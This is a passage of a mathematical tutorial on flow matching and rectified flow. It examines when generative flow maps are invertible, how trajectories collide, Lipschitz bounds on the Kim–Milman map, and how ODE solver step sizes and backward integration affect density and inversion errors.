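| 170° | 0.087 | 23 |
| 179° | 0.0087 | 229 |
| 180° | 0 | infinite |

At 179° the flow is invertible, but it squeezes the plane by a factor of more than 100 and then stretches it back. An error at the halfway point therefore grows by the same factor whether you integrate forward or backward.

### Burgers' equation

A point that moves in a straight line at constant speed keeps its velocity. On a line, this means that the velocity field satisfies

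∂v/∂t + v ∂v/∂x = 0,

the inviscid Burgers equation, a standard model of how waves steepen and break. Liu and colleagues note that any straight flow must satisfy this equation or its counterpart in more dimensions.

A point that starts at ξ with initial velocity v₀(ξ) is at ξ + t v₀(ξ) at time t. Where v₀ slopes downward, the points behind move faster than the points ahead. If the steepest downward slope is −κ, the first neighbours meet at t = 1/κ. This agrees with the formula above because v₀(ξ) = T(ξ) − ξ, so an eigenvalue −m of DT corresponds to κ = 1 + m. For T(x) = −x on a line, κ = 2 and the points collide at t = 1/2. Since a generative flow ends at t = 1, a smooth initial velocity leads to a collision before the end exactly when κ exceeds 1.

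De la cruz and Rojas-Matamoros (2026), in *Global entropy solutions of the Cauchy problem for the Burgers equation*, extend the criterion to points that lose speed through friction. Neighbours meet when a point with initial speed 1 has travelled a distance of 1/κ, so with enough friction all points can stop before any of them collide.

After the first collision, physicists usually continue the solution by letting trajectories merge into a shock, where the velocity jumps. The continued solution satisfies a one-sided bound like those discussed earlier, so a point in the shock can no longer be traced back to a unique starting position.

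### Neighbours and distant points

A vanishing determinant indicates only collisions between neighbouring points. Suppose the noise lies on the intervals [0, 1] and [3, 4], and T swaps them by shifting the first 3 units right and the second 3 units left. T has slope 1 on both intervals, so the chord map has derivative 1 at every time. Yet at t = 1/2 the chord map sends both intervals onto [1.5, 2.5], so two starting points land on each point there.

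Suppose that T is a smooth map on the whole space and T(x) = Bx + R(x), where B is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and R is bounded. The chord map is then proper at every time, so by Hadamard's theorem it is one-to-one at time t if its Jacobian determinant is nonzero everywhere at that time.

For maps of this form in three dimensions, Pham and colleagues also prove when collisions affect more than a few exceptional points. Suppose that at some point DT has one positive eigenvalue and two different negative ones, say −3 and −1. Between t = 1/4 and t = 1/2, one factor of the chord map's determinant is negative and the other two are positive, so the map flips orientation near that point. A one-to-one map that stays within a bounded distance of an orientation-preserving linear map cannot flip orientation anywhere, so collisions have positive probability throughout that interval.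 If the two negative eigenvalues are equal, as for the half turn, the interval shrinks to a single moment at which the determinant touches zero. The collision then does not affect a training loss that averages over time.

### Straight flows from independent pairs

Straight trajectories are useful because a single Euler step follows them exactly. In *One-Shot Generative Flows*, Tsimpos, Sharp and Marzouk (2026) ask whether a flow can have straight trajectories without first computing which noise point goes with which data point. They require the velocity field to have a bounded Lipschitz constant so that the flow is invertible.

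With the usual straight training paths, the answer is no. Under smoothness conditions, the flow is straight only if each noise point has exactly one partner. To see why, let ρ be the density at time t, a the average acceleration of the training paths through a point, and Π the covariance matrix of their velocities there. Then

ρ × (acceleration of the flow) = ρa − div(ρΠ).

The scatter of velocities, Π, acts like pressure in a gas and bends the trajectories. Straight training paths have no acceleration, so a straight flow needs div(ρΠ) = 0. Multiplying this equation by the position and integrating over space shows that the total scatter is zero. All paths through a given place and time therefore have the same velocity, so at t = 0 each noise point has only one partner. Conversely, a smooth one-to-one pairing T gives a straight flow if its Jacobian matrix is positive semi-definite everywhere.

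Curved, random training paths can do better. For independent Gaussian endpoints, Tsimpos and colleagues use

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ + √(2t(1 − t)) z,

where z is extra Gaussian noise with a suitable covariance. On a line, let x₀ have standard deviation 1, x₁ have standard deviation 3 and z have variance 3. The variance at time t is

(1 − t)² + 9t² + 6t(1 − t) = (1 + 2t)².

The standard deviation grows linearly, so every trajectory of the flow is straight. Without the extra noise, the term 6t(1 − t) is missing and the trajectories curve.

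No such construction exists for data with well-separated clusters. In the simplest case, the distribution is the same at both ends, with half of it in each of two separate intervals. Trajectories on a line keep their order, so the flow has to return each point to where it started. If the trajectories are straight, the points never move, and the gap between the intervals must stay empty at all times. But half the time, independent pairing joins a start in one interval to an end in the other, and any continuous path between them has to pass through the gap, which contradicts the requirement that it stay empty.

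Tsimpos and colleagues extend the argument to any number of dimensions when the two clusters have different probabilities. In one dimension, they also extend it to Gaussian noise and data that lie almost entirely in two clusters. The gap between the clusters can then contain a little probability, so the proof requires a limit on how abruptly the random paths may move. It is not known whether the obstruction holds in higher dimensions for data without completely empty gaps.

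Without the Lipschitz requirement, the flow map can fail to be invertible. For example, every noise point could move in a straight line to the origin, arriving at a time τ between 0 and 1, and then move in a straight line to an independently drawn data point. Each path has two straight pieces, and only one velocity occurs at each place and time, except at τ. This construction works for any two distributions. But before τ the velocity is −x/(τ − t), whose slope in x has an infinite integral over time up to τ, and at τ all the points are at the origin, so their starting points can't be recovered.

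### Flow matching on fixed input–output pairs

When generating images, it does not matter which noise point leads to which picture. In regression and classification, the model has to learn the pairing, so averaging at crossings does harm. *Simulation-Free Training of Neural ODEs on Paired Data* (2024) demonstrates this with four points on the left side of the plane, each paired with a point on the right, in a different vertical order. A neural ODE trained by solving its equation at every step connected the correct pairs, but along winding paths that took many network evaluations. Flow matching along straight lines trained much faster, but the network learned the mean velocity at the crossings, and points ended up at the wrong partners. The four outputs together were still correct, so a test that compares only distributions would not have revealed the error.

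The proposed remedy is to learn where the lines run by training two embedding networks together with the velocity field. One network embeds each input, the other embeds its label, and flow matching trains the velocity field to carry the first embedding to the second. If the label network is one-to-one, the flow matching loss can reach zero only if the paths in the embedding space do not cross.

The loss is also zero if both networks output a constant. Requiring a decoder to recover the label from its embedding prevents this. In a subtler failure, only the input network collapses, so all paths start at 0. A path ending at z₁ is then at t z₁ at time t, and dividing by t gives the correct velocity z₁ at every time after 0, regardless of the input. The method counters this by training more often at t = 0, where the division is impossible. In experiments on regression and image classification,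 it outperformed earlier neural ODEs with far fewer network evaluations.

Invertibility holds only for the flow between embeddings. Training does not require the input network to be one-to-one, and if the network gives two images the same embedding, solving the flow backward cannot separate them.

### What rectified flow removes

Liu and colleagues straighten a flow with a procedure called reflow. They run a trained flow on fresh noise, pair each noise point with its output, and train a second flow on these fixed pairs. The training paths are the chords of the first flow's map, so the collision formula applies with T = φ₁. If no chords collide, the second flow follows them and is straight. If some do, training again averages their velocities, and the second flow is curved but can still be invertible.

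Liu and colleagues prove that reflow never increases the average cost of moving noise to data, for any cost that is a convex function of the displacement. They also prove that at least one of the first K rounds has a mean squared deviation from straightness of at most E‖x₁ − x₀‖²/K. This does not guarantee that any particular round removes all crossings. In their image experiments, one round was enough to generate good images with a single Euler step, and they advise against many rounds because network errors accumulate. Their theorems assume unique trajectories. Mena and colleagues remark that nobody had formally verified this assumption for a general class of distributions.

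Pham and colleagues determine when one round of reflow is enough in theory. Two chords can collide only if the vector between the corresponding trajectories of the first flow turns by 180 degrees. With Gaussian noise and independent pairing, this vector's total turn is at most half the time integral of the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the velocity field's Jacobian, averaged along the segment between the two points.

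If the negative log-density of the data has curvature between a and b in every direction, with a > 0, the turn is at most ¼ ln(b/a) radians. This is below 180 degrees if b/a is less than e^(4π), or about 287,000. For a mixture of spherical Gaussian clusters with a common standard deviation σ, the turn stays below 180 degrees if no two centres are more than about 7.1σ apart.

In three or more dimensions, neither threshold can be raised. Just beyond the second threshold, Pham and colleagues build a mixture whose chords collide. They arrange pairs of clusters around an axis like the steps of a spiral staircase, which twists neighbouring trajectories by half a turn. Other mixtures remain safe at any distance, including all those with only two such clusters.

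The optimal transport map pairs noise with data to minimize the average squared distance between them. In one dimension, one round of rectified flow finds this map whenever trajectories are unique. In higher dimensions, straight pairings need not be optimal. Liu (2022), in *Rectified Flow*, therefore restricted the velocity field to gradients of a function, and claimed that a pairing is then optimal exactly when reflow leaves it unchanged, or equivalently when its loss is zero.

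Hertrich and colleagues refute this with two small discs of noise, centred at (−2, 1) and (2, −1), and two discs of data, centred at (−2, −1) and (2, 1). Moving each noise disc vertically gives a squared distance of 2² = 4 per point, and moving it horizontally gives 4² = 16. Neither pairing produces crossings, and both have gradient velocity fields and zero loss, so reflow leaves the horizontal pairing unchanged despite its larger squared distance. Liu's proof uses straight trajectories everywhere, but zero loss guarantees them only where the probability density is positive. The theorem holds if the training paths reach the whole space at every time and the field is smooth enough. The failure of optimality does not affect invertibility, since both pairings are one-to-one.

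Hertrich and colleagues' other objection does concern collisions. If every noise point x is paired with −x, the paths collide only at t = 1/2. A single moment contributes nothing to an average over time, so the loss is exactly zero even though trajectories through that moment are not unique.

Adding a little noise can make trajectories unique again, but the flow may still not reproduce the pairing. For example, if x + 0.01w is paired with −x on a line, where x and w are independent standard Gaussians, the smallest possible loss is about 0.03, while the average squared distance between partners is about 4. Since trajectories on a line cannot change order, the flow returns each point almost to where it started instead of taking it to the other side of zero. On the way, it shrinks all distances by a factor of about 200. A flow can therefore have a low flow matching loss even if it gets the pairing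 completely wrong and is badly conditioned.

Hertrich and colleagues expect such exact collisions to be rare in practice because they depend on symmetry. They prove that trajectories are unique if the noise points paired with each data point have a smooth, positive density. Independent pairing with Gaussian noise satisfies this condition, but reflow pairs do not, because each output comes from a single noise point. It is not known in general whether trajectories stay unique through repeated rounds of reflow, but mixing fresh Gaussian noise into the starting points before each round guarantees that they do. *Limit Points of Reflow with Minibatch Optimal Transport* (2026) defines a weaker kind of rectified pairing that exists even when trajectories are not unique, although there may then be several such pairings.

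A test on the trained flow can detect problems that the training loss misses. Pham and colleagues solve the equation from fresh noise points, pick a random time on each trajectory, and average the squared difference between the velocity there and the total displacement x(1) − x(0). A straight flow gives 0. They compute an upper confidence bound from the spread of the results and stop reflow once it falls below a chosen tolerance. In the example with x + 0.01w, the displacement is almost zero while the speed is about 2|x| nearly all the time, so the exact flow scores about 4, although its training loss is only 0.03.

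## Examine the velocity field that flow matching tries to learn

Suppose the network computed the marginal velocity u exactly. Whether the flow of u has an inverse depends on the data. Assume for now that the noise is standard Gaussian and is paired independently with the data, the usual choice for images.

### Gaussian data

Take data on a line with distribution N(0, s²), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The position xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ on a training path is then Gaussian too, with variance (1 − t)² + t²s². Its covariance with the path's velocity, x₁ − x₀, is ts² − (1 − t). For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the conditional average equals the covariance divided by the variance, times the observed value, so

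u(x, t) = (ts² − (1 − t)) x / ((1 − t)² + t²s²).

The factor ts² − (1 − t) is half the time derivative of the variance. The logarithm of |x| therefore changes at the same rate as the logarithm of the standard deviation, and the trajectories are

x(t) = x₀ √((1 − t)² + t²s²).

At time 1 the flow map is φ₁(x) = sx, a diffeomorphism for every positive s. Its Jacobian determinant is s in one dimension and sᵈ in d dimensions, and its inverse stretches distances by 1/s. Most of the contraction comes late. With s = 0.01, the slope of u is −1 at t = 0, about −50 at t = 0.99 and +1 at t = 1. If s = 0, all the data sits at the origin and u is −x/(1 − t). The scale factor 1 − t then reaches zero at time 1, so the flow map has no inverse there.

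Mena and colleagues derive a formula for the flow map between two arbitrary Gaussians. For standard Gaussian noise and data with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, it reduces to φ₁(x) = m + Σ^(1/2) x. The singular values of this map are the standard deviations of the data along its principal axes. If the largest is 10 and the smallest is 0.001, the condition number is 10,000.

### A finite training set

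A training set is thinner still, because single points have no width in any direction. Let the data be n equally likely points a₁, …, aₙ. A training path that passes through x at time t on its way to aₖ started at (x − t aₖ)/(1 − t) and moves with velocity (aₖ − x)/(1 − t). Averaging over the possible endpoints gives

u(x, t) = Σ wₖ (aₖ − x)/(1 − t),

where the weights wₖ add up to 1 and are proportional to the noise density at the starting points, exp(−|x − t aₖ|² / (2(1 − t)²)). At each moment the trajectory heads for a weighted average of the training images, at the speed that would get it there exactly at time 1.

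The Jacobian matrix of u shows how the flow distorts distances. Let C be the covariance matrix of the training images under the weights wₖ, and I the identity matrix. Differentiating the formula gives

(t C/(1 − t)² − I) / (1 − t).

Since C has no negative eigenvalues, no eigenvalue of this matrix is below −1/(1 − t). Two trajectories can therefore approach each other at a relative rate of at most 1/(1 − t), and adding up these rates gives

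|φₜ(x) − φₜ(y)| ≥ (1 − t) |x − y|.

The same argument works for any bounded data distribution, with C as the covariance of the data given the current position. If the exact flow of u stops at t = 0.999, its inverse stretches distances by a factor of at most 1,000.

Nothing comparable limits the stretching in the forward direction. For two training points at −1 and 1, the flow map stretches distances near zero by a factor of

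(1 − t) exp(t²/(2(1 − t)²)),

which is about 600 at t = 0.8 and 4 × 10¹⁶ at t = 0.9. So the theorem that the flow map is bi-Lipschitz at every time before 1 is correct, but the constants soon become too large to be of practical use.

Pierret and colleagues divide the noise space into cells, one for each training image, where a cell contains all the noise points that end at that image at time 1. They prove that every cell is open and simply connected. Simply connected means that the cell is in one piece and any loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Near time 1, the velocity points inward on a small sphere around each image, so a trajectory inside the sphere stays there and ends at the image. To shrink a loop of noise points, one can run the flow forward until the whole loop is inside the sphere, shrink it there, and then run the flow backward, which is possible because the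 flow is invertible before time 1.

With 50,000 training images, each cell holds 1/50,000 of the noise, and all of it lands on one image. Solving backward from the image doesn't reveal this. Pierret and colleagues prove that if a backward solution starts at a training image just before time 1, its result converges to a single noise point as the starting time approaches 1. That point looks like the image's encoding, but every other point in the cell leads to the same image.

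A network with a finite Lipschitz constant can't reproduce the collapse exactly, so its exact flow stays invertible. But the more closely it follows u near time 1, the more it contracts each cell. If it contracts a cell by a factor of 1,000 in every direction, inverting the flow turns an error of 0.0001 in the image into an error of 0.1 in the noise point. In 3,072 dimensions, the same contraction raises the log-density at the training image by about 21,000. A large gap between the log-likelihoods of training images and new images is therefore a warning that the inverse may amplify errors, as well as a warning of memorization.

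Pierret and colleagues' theorems do not cover trained networks, but in their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a simple trained model produced cells that closely resembled the exact ones on a two-dimensional slice.

If the training images lie in a flat subspace, then by time t the flow has multiplied a noise point's initial distance from that subspace by exactly 1 − t. Any 1,000 images span at most 999 dimensions, so in a space of 3,072 dimensions at least 2,073 directions collapse in this way. The same happens for a continuous distribution on a flat subspace. A curved surface should produce similar behaviour close to time 1, when the weights are concentrated on a small, almost flat piece of it.

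Real data usually scatters a little around such a surface. If the surface is a flat subspace and the scatter is Gaussian with standard deviation s, independent of position along the subspace, the earlier formula applies to the perpendicular directions. The final scale factor in those directions is s. The map is then invertible, but with s = 0.001 its inverse magnifies perpendicular errors by a factor of 1,000.

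We can also add the scatter on purpose. Pierret and colleagues show that if each training point becomes a small Gaussian with standard deviation s, the flow map is a bi-Lipschitz diffeomorphism even at time 1. The Jacobian matrix of the new velocity field equals the one from the N(0, s²) example plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so the flow shrinks no distance to less than s times its original length. If we add noise with s = 0.01 to every image, the inverse of the ideal flow therefore stretches distances by at most a factor of 100.

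### A Lipschitz constant that diverges without harm

The collapse onto training images comes with a Lipschitz constant that goes to infinity, but such a constant does not prove that invertibility fails. Let both the noise and the data now be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Mena and colleagues compute the velocity for this case. For t up to 1/2 it is

- z(1 − 2t)/(2t(1 − t)) for z ≤ t,
- (1 − 2z)/(2(1 − t)) for z between t and 1 − t,
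- −(1 − z)(1 − 2t)/(2t(1 − t)) for z ≥ 1 − t.

The velocity field's Lipschitz constant at time t is at most 1/(2t(1 − t)). Near the ends of the time interval, the slope comes close to this bound, at about 50 for t = 0.01 and 500 for t = 0.001. The constant's integral from time 0 is infinite, so the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem does not apply. Mena and colleagues prove uniqueness with a generalization of Nagumo's criterion, which applies because the constant grows only like c/t, with c = 1/2, as t approaches 0.

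Swapping noise and data reverses the direction of time, and here the two have the same distribution, so u(z, 1 − t) = −u(z, t). The second half of the flow therefore undoes the first, and the final map is the identity. The intermediate maps can still distort the interval greatly. By t = 1/2, the flow moves a starting point z in the left half of the interval to √(z/2), so 0.0001 moves to 0.007. The slope of this map is 35 at z = 0.0001 and grows without limit as z approaches 0.

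The steep slopes don't stop the flow map from being invertible because they occur only in a narrow strip beside each edge, of width t near the start and 1 − t near the end. A trajectory that starts inside the interval is outside these strips when t is close to 0 and when it is close to 1. With a single data point, the slope is −1/(1 − t) everywhere, so the contraction affects every trajectory.

### When the ideal flow exists and is unique

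Mena and colleagues prove in two settings that the trajectories of rectified flow with independent pairing exist and are unique.

In the bounded setting, noise and data have continuous densities on the same bounded convex region, and both densities stay above some positive number. The densities must also satisfy a condition on how fast they vary, which holds if they are Lipschitz, for example. Each starting point in the interior then has exactly one trajectory. The proof must show that trajectories stay away from the boundary, where the velocity can be discontinuous. A point that kept its current velocity would arrive at time 1 at the average of its possible endpoints, which lies in the region because the region is convex. The distance to the boundary at time t is therefore at least (1 − t) times the initial distance.

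This estimate allows a trajectory to reach the boundary at time 1, but Mena and colleagues prove that almost none do. Since the same assumptions apply to noise and data, the result also holds backward in time, so the final map is one-to-one outside a set of probability zero. For Lipschitz densities, they also bound the map's Lipschitz constant on points that start and end away from the boundary. This bound grows exponentially as the points' starting and ending distances from the boundary shrink. The theorem requires noise and data to occupy the same convex region, so it does not cover Gaussian noise with bounded data.

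In the unbounded setting, both densities are positive everywhere and strongly log-concave, meaning that the curvature of −log p, where p is the density, is at least some constant α > 0 in every direction. For N(0, s²), the curvature is 1/s². If the second derivatives of −log p are also bounded and vary smoothly enough, a single constant bounds the derivatives of u at all points and times, including t = 1. The flow map is then twice continuously differentiable, and by Grönwall's inequality it is a bi-Lipschitz diffeomorphism. Strong log-concavity excludes data with several clusters, since a log-concave density has only one peak.

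### Lipschitz bounds for the probability flow

Results for more general data come from the study of a map that Young-Heon Kim and Emanuel Milman constructed in 2012. They start from the data and gradually replace it with Gaussian noise, so that after time r a data point X has become

e⁻ʳ X + √(1 − e⁻²ʳ) Z,

where Z is standard Gaussian. A deterministic velocity field can reproduce the distributions of this random process. Researchers on diffusion models call the resulting equation the probability flow ODE. Solving it from pure noise back to the data gives the Kim–Milman map. The mixtures of data and noise are the same as on the straight paths of flow matching, apart from a rescaling of space and time. With Gaussian noise and independent pairing, flow matching therefore aims at the same final map.

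Most theorems about this map show that it has a finite Lipschitz constant. That is less than we need. Let S be the symmetric part of the velocity field's Jacobian matrix. The separation δ of two neighbouring trajectories satisfies

d|δ|²/dt = 2 δᵀSδ.

If all eigenvalues of S lie between −m(t) and M(t), then

exp(−∫m dt) |δ₀| ≤ |δ| ≤ exp(∫M dt) |δ₀|.

The upper bound M limits how far the forward map stretches distances, and only m limits the inverse. Conforti and Eichinger (2025), in *A coupling approach to Lipschitz transport maps*, state both halves as a lemma. On a line, the flow map is the increasing map that turns the noise distribution into the data distribution, so we can compute both factors exactly:

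| Data on a line | Largest stretch of the map | Largest stretch of its inverse |
|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 0 | no inverse |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | unbounded |
| Two equal Gaussian clusters at −1 and 1, standard deviation 0.25 | 745 | 4 |

The map onto a single point has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant but no inverse. For uniform data, the map is the cumulative distribution function of the Gaussian. It is one-to-one, but noise at 3 lands so close to the edge of the data that the inverse magnifies small errors there by a factor of 226, and noise at 4 by about 7,500. Data exactly at 0 or 1 has no corresponding noise point. For the two clusters, the forward map magnifies errors instead, because it has to move neighbouring noise points far apart to leave a gap between the clusters, while the inverse magnifies errors little.

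**Log-concave data.** For strongly log-concave data with curvature at least α, the eigenvalues at noise time r are at most

(1 − α) / (α(e²ʳ − 1) + 1).

The integral over all r is −½ ln α, so the map's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√α, as Kim and Milman proved. Gaussian data reaches this bound. If the curvature is also at most κ, the Cramér–Rao inequality gives the matching lower bound on the eigenvalues, with κ in place of α. The singular values of the map then lie between 1/√κ and 1/√α. For example, if α = 0.01 and κ = 10,000, the map stretches distances by at most 10 and its inverse by at most 100.

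**Log-Lipschitz perturbations.** Data with several clusters requires a weaker assumption. Suppose the density is proportional to exp(−V + H), where V has curvature at least α and H has Lipschitz constant L. Gaussian clusters with a common covariance matrix have this form. Chewi, Pooladian and Zhang (2026), in *Stability of the Kim-Milman flow map*, work with an explicit upper bound on the eigenvalues for this case. Its integral gives a Lipschitz constant of at most

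(1/√α) exp(L²/(2α) + 2L/√α).

With α = 1 and L = 3, this is about 36,000. The quadratic term is unavoidable, as a one-dimensional example with α = 1 in *Caffarelli Estimates under Lipschitz Perturbations* (Gwóźdź, 2026) shows. The increasing map in that example has a Lipschitz constant of at least exp(L²/2), or about 90 for L = 3. The paper's main theorem bounds both the optimal transport map and its inverse, with constants that depend only on L. The bound does not carry over to the flow map, which generally differs from the optimal transport map in more than one dimension.

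**Hölder perturbations.** *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) allows rougher perturbations, which can change over a short distance d by up to a constant times d^β, with β between 0 and 1. It also requires that the data has bounded support, V has bounded curvature, or the perturbation is bounded. The upper bound on the eigenvalues then grows like r^(β/2 − 1) near r = 0, where the flow reaches the data. Its integral is finite for every positive β, so the map is Lipschitz.

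The lower bound in the same paper, by contrast, falls like −1/r in general, and the integral of that is infinite. Stéphanovitch proves that this rate cannot be improved for data with bounded support, which fits the uniform example in the table. But if V has bounded curvature and the data fills the whole space, the better rate holds for both bounds, so the map and its inverse both have finite Lipschitz constants.

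Conforti and Eichinger also control both directions. For Gaussian noise, their theorem covers data whose density is the Gaussian density times exp(−W), where W is Lipschitz. The constants do not depend on the dimension, but they can grow doubly exponentially with the Lipschitz constant of W. The theorem also holds for other noise distributions, even if −log p curves upward only at large distances.

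Chewi, Eichinger and Pooladian (2026) prove in *Near-Lipschitz stability of the Kim-Milman flow map* that the Kim–Milman map exists for every data distribution with finite variance. This includes a finite training set, for which the map is constant on each cell and jumps at the boundaries between cells, so it has no inverse. Proving that the probability flow exists therefore doesn't show that the map is invertible.

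### From the ideal field to a trained one

The same paper compares the maps for two data distributions. If one distribution is regular enough for its map to be Lipschitz, the root-mean-square distance between the maps is at most a constant times the distance between the distributions, up to a logarithmic factor. The distance between the distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other.

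Suppose the true data distribution is a standard Gaussian on a line, so the ideal map is the identity. A training set of n samples gives a staircase with n flat steps instead. As n grows, the staircase gets arbitrarily close to the identity in root-mean-square distance, but it never has an inverse because it is constant on each step.

A trained velocity field raises the same difficulty, because the flow matching loss measures the error in the velocity and the inverse depends on the velocity's derivatives. Suppose that on a line the ideal velocity is zero and the network outputs

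v(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x).

The mean squared error is about 0.00005. The velocity is zero at every multiple of π/1000, and no trajectory can cross these points, so no sample moves more than 0.0032 and the samples look unchanged. But the slope of v ranges from −10 to 10, and near every other one of these points the flow shrinks distances by a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 in one unit of time. The flow is still invertible because v is Lipschitz, but its inverse magnifies small errors there by the same factor.

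Mena and colleagues bound how far a velocity error can shift the positions. If the ideal field has Lipschitz constant L and the error is at most Δ everywhere in a large enough region, the ideal and learned trajectories differ by at most Δ(eᴸ − 1)/L, provided that this bound is not too large. With L = 2 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.032. It depends on the maximum error, whereas the training loss is an average. The bound also does not limit how much the trained flow distorts distances.

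They also bound the error in the slope, but for a different estimator, which computes the velocity from estimates of the two densities. Their proof that the slope error is small away from the boundary requires both the estimated log-densities and their derivatives to be accurate. The loss used to train a neural network with flow matching includes no such condition on derivatives. It also gives little weight to places that training paths rarely pass through, such as the gap between two clusters, where the ideal slope is largest.

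The trained field's derivatives therefore have to be measured separately. With independent Gaussian noise, the ideal Jacobian matrix is symmetric and has no eigenvalue below −1/(1 − t). One can follow trajectories of the trained network and compute the smallest eigenvalue of S at points along them. A value well below −1/(1 − t) must come from network error, as the slope of −10 does in the sine example at any time before t = 0.9. If −m(t) is the smallest eigenvalue of S along a trajectory, the inverse magnifies small errors at the trajectory's endpoint by at most exp(∫m dt).

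## Choose a solver and test the round trip

The contraction rate m also limits the solver's step size. Under the exact flow of a Lipschitz field, two points can come very close but never meet. A solver moves points in jumps, so on a line, a point can jump over its neighbour, which folds the computed map.

### How large an Euler step can be

At a given time, one Euler step is the map F(x) = x + h v(x). If v has Lipschitz constant L, then h v has Lipschitz constant hL. If hL is below 1, the step is the identity plus a contraction, which is always one-to-one and onto.

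This condition is stricter than necessary, because L measures stretching as well as contraction and only contraction brings points together. Let m be the smallest number such that

(v(x) − v(y)) · (x − y) ≥ −m |x − y|²

for all x and y. The number −m is the lower one-sided bound of v. Multiplying the inequality by h and adding |x − y|² to both sides gives

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ (1 − hm) |x − y|².

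If hm < 1, the right side is positive for any two different points, so F maps them to different points. The left side is at most |F(x) − F(y)| |x − y|, so undoing the step stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/(1 − hm).

The number m never exceeds L and can be much smaller. The rotation field (−πy, πx) has L = π but m = 0, so its Euler steps are one-to-one at any step size. If every step is one-to-one, the whole computed map is too.

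Now take v(x) = −3 tanh(x), which pulls points on a line toward zero. Its slope lies between −3 and 0, so L and m are both 3. The exact trajectories satisfy

sinh x(t) = e⁻³ᵗ sinh x₀,

and the flow map is a diffeomorphism at every time. An Euler step with h = 0.5 is F(x) = x − 1.5 tanh(x). Its slope is −0.5 at zero but close to 1 far from zero, so the map turns around in between, at x ≈ ±0.66. The points −1.288, 0 and 1.288 all land on 0. In fact, every output between about −0.21 and 0.21 has three preimages, and 89 percent of standard Gaussian noise lands in that interval. With h = 0.25, the slope of the step lies between 0.25 and 1, so the step is invertible.

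More accurate solvers can fold too. The midpoint method first takes half an Euler step and then uses the velocity found there for the full step. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that such a step is one-to-one if

hL(1 + hL/2) < 1,

which means hL < √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73. They need this condition because the change-of-variables formula fails for a step that is not one-to-one. It is sufficient but not necessary. For −3 tanh(x), the midpoint step is still one-to-one at h = 0.5, where hL = 1.5. At h = 1 it has slope 2.5 at zero and −0.8 at 1.288, so it folds.

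### The trace formula and the step's own determinant

Programs for CNFs usually compute the log-density by adding up h div v along the computed trajectory. For the step with h = 0.5 from x = 0, the divergence is −3, so the formula gives a factor of e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.223. This is the slope of the exact flow at zero, but the slope of the step is −0.5. The formula therefore gives the wrong size for the step's slope and misses the negative sign that indicates the fold.

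With standard Gaussian noise, the three preimages of 0 contribute 0.80, 0.29 and 0.29 to the output density at 0, for a total of 1.37. The trace formula gives 1.79 for a sample that starts at 0 and 0.26 for one that starts at 1.288, although both end at 0.

An invertible step can also come with a wrong density. Four steps with h = 0.25 shrink a small interval around zero by a factor of 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.004, while the trace formula gives e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. With A the Jacobian matrix of v, the two calculations differ because

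log det(I + hA) = h tr A − (h²/2) tr(A²) + …,

and the trace formula keeps only the first term. Over one unit of time the difference is about h/2 times the integral of tr(A²). It grows with the dimension: for 3,072 coordinates that all contract at rate 1, steps of 0.01 already cause an error of about 15 in the log-density.

To compute importance weights, we need the density of the samples the solver actually produces. In low dimensions, we can get the Jacobian determinant of the computed map by solving dJ/dt = AJ with the same solver and steps. Euler's method then multiplies J by I + hA at each step, which is exactly the Jacobian matrix of that step. In high dimensions, the practical option is to reduce h until the log-density stops changing.

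### Why running the solver backward is not the inverse

To undo the Euler step y = x + h v(x), we have to solve for x. Running the solver backward instead computes y − h v(y), which uses the velocity at the end of the step rather than at its start. With v(x) = −3 tanh(x) and h = 0.25, the step sends 1 to 0.43, and the backward step sends 0.43 to 0.73 rather than back to 1. For a smooth field, the error of one round trip is about h²|Av|, so halving h cuts it to about a quarter.

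If hL is below 1, we can compute the true inverse of the step by repeating x ← y − h v(x). If the step folds, the equation x + h v(x) = y can have several solutions. *ANODE* gives the example x − 3 max(0, x) = −2, which has the solutions x = −2 and x = 1.

The backward step has its own step-size limit. It is one-to-one if h times the largest expansion rate of v is below 1. For v(x) = 10x, forward Euler steps of any size are invertible, but a backward step with h = 0.1 sends every point to zero.

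Smaller steps reduce these errors but cannot restore digits that rounding has removed. Suppose dx/dt = −10(x − 1), so all points move toward 1. After one unit of time, starting points 1.5 and 1.2 are at about 1.000023 and 1.000009. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, the next number above 1 is about 1.001, so the computer stores both as 1. Single precision stores them as different numbers, each with a rounding error of up to 0.00000006. The reverse flow multiplies distances by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so the error in the recovered starting point can reach 0.0013.

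*ANODE* made this objection in 2019 to the memory-saving training method of Chen and colleagues, which solves the equation backward to recompute the trajectory instead of storing it. The paper reports that solving dz/dt = −100z forward and backward over one unit of time, to within 1 percent, takes about 200,000 steps. If the coefficient is −10,000, reversal is impossible in double precision. Realistic layers can be nearly as hard to reverse. For dz/dt = max(0, Wz), where W is a random 100 × 100 Gaussian matrix, a round trip accurate to single precision took 10,000 steps. Rescaling W to a norm of about 1 made the reversal feasible.

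The errors also affected training. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, recomputing the trajectory gave worse results than storing parts of it, and with an adaptive solver, training diverged in the first epoch.

### Fixed and adaptive steps

A fixed-step solver applies the same formula to every input, so the computed map is as smooth as v. We can check that hm < 1 for each step, differentiate the map and invert it step by step. But fixed steps do not guarantee accuracy, and the solver gives no warning when they are too large.

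The round trip becomes more accurate as the steps shrink. A residual network adds a correction to its input at each layer, so each layer resembles an Euler step, and more layers correspond to smaller steps. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) prove in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that a backward pass can recover the intermediate values if the network is deep enough and its corrections are Lipschitz.

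An adaptive solver estimates the error of each step, usually by comparing the results of two formulas of different order, and shortens the step if the estimate exceeds a tolerance. For dz/dt = −max(0, 10z) from z = 1, *ANODE* reports that MATLAB's adaptive solver ode45 had a round-trip error of 1 percent with 11 steps and 0.4 percent with 18, and needed 211 steps to reach single precision.

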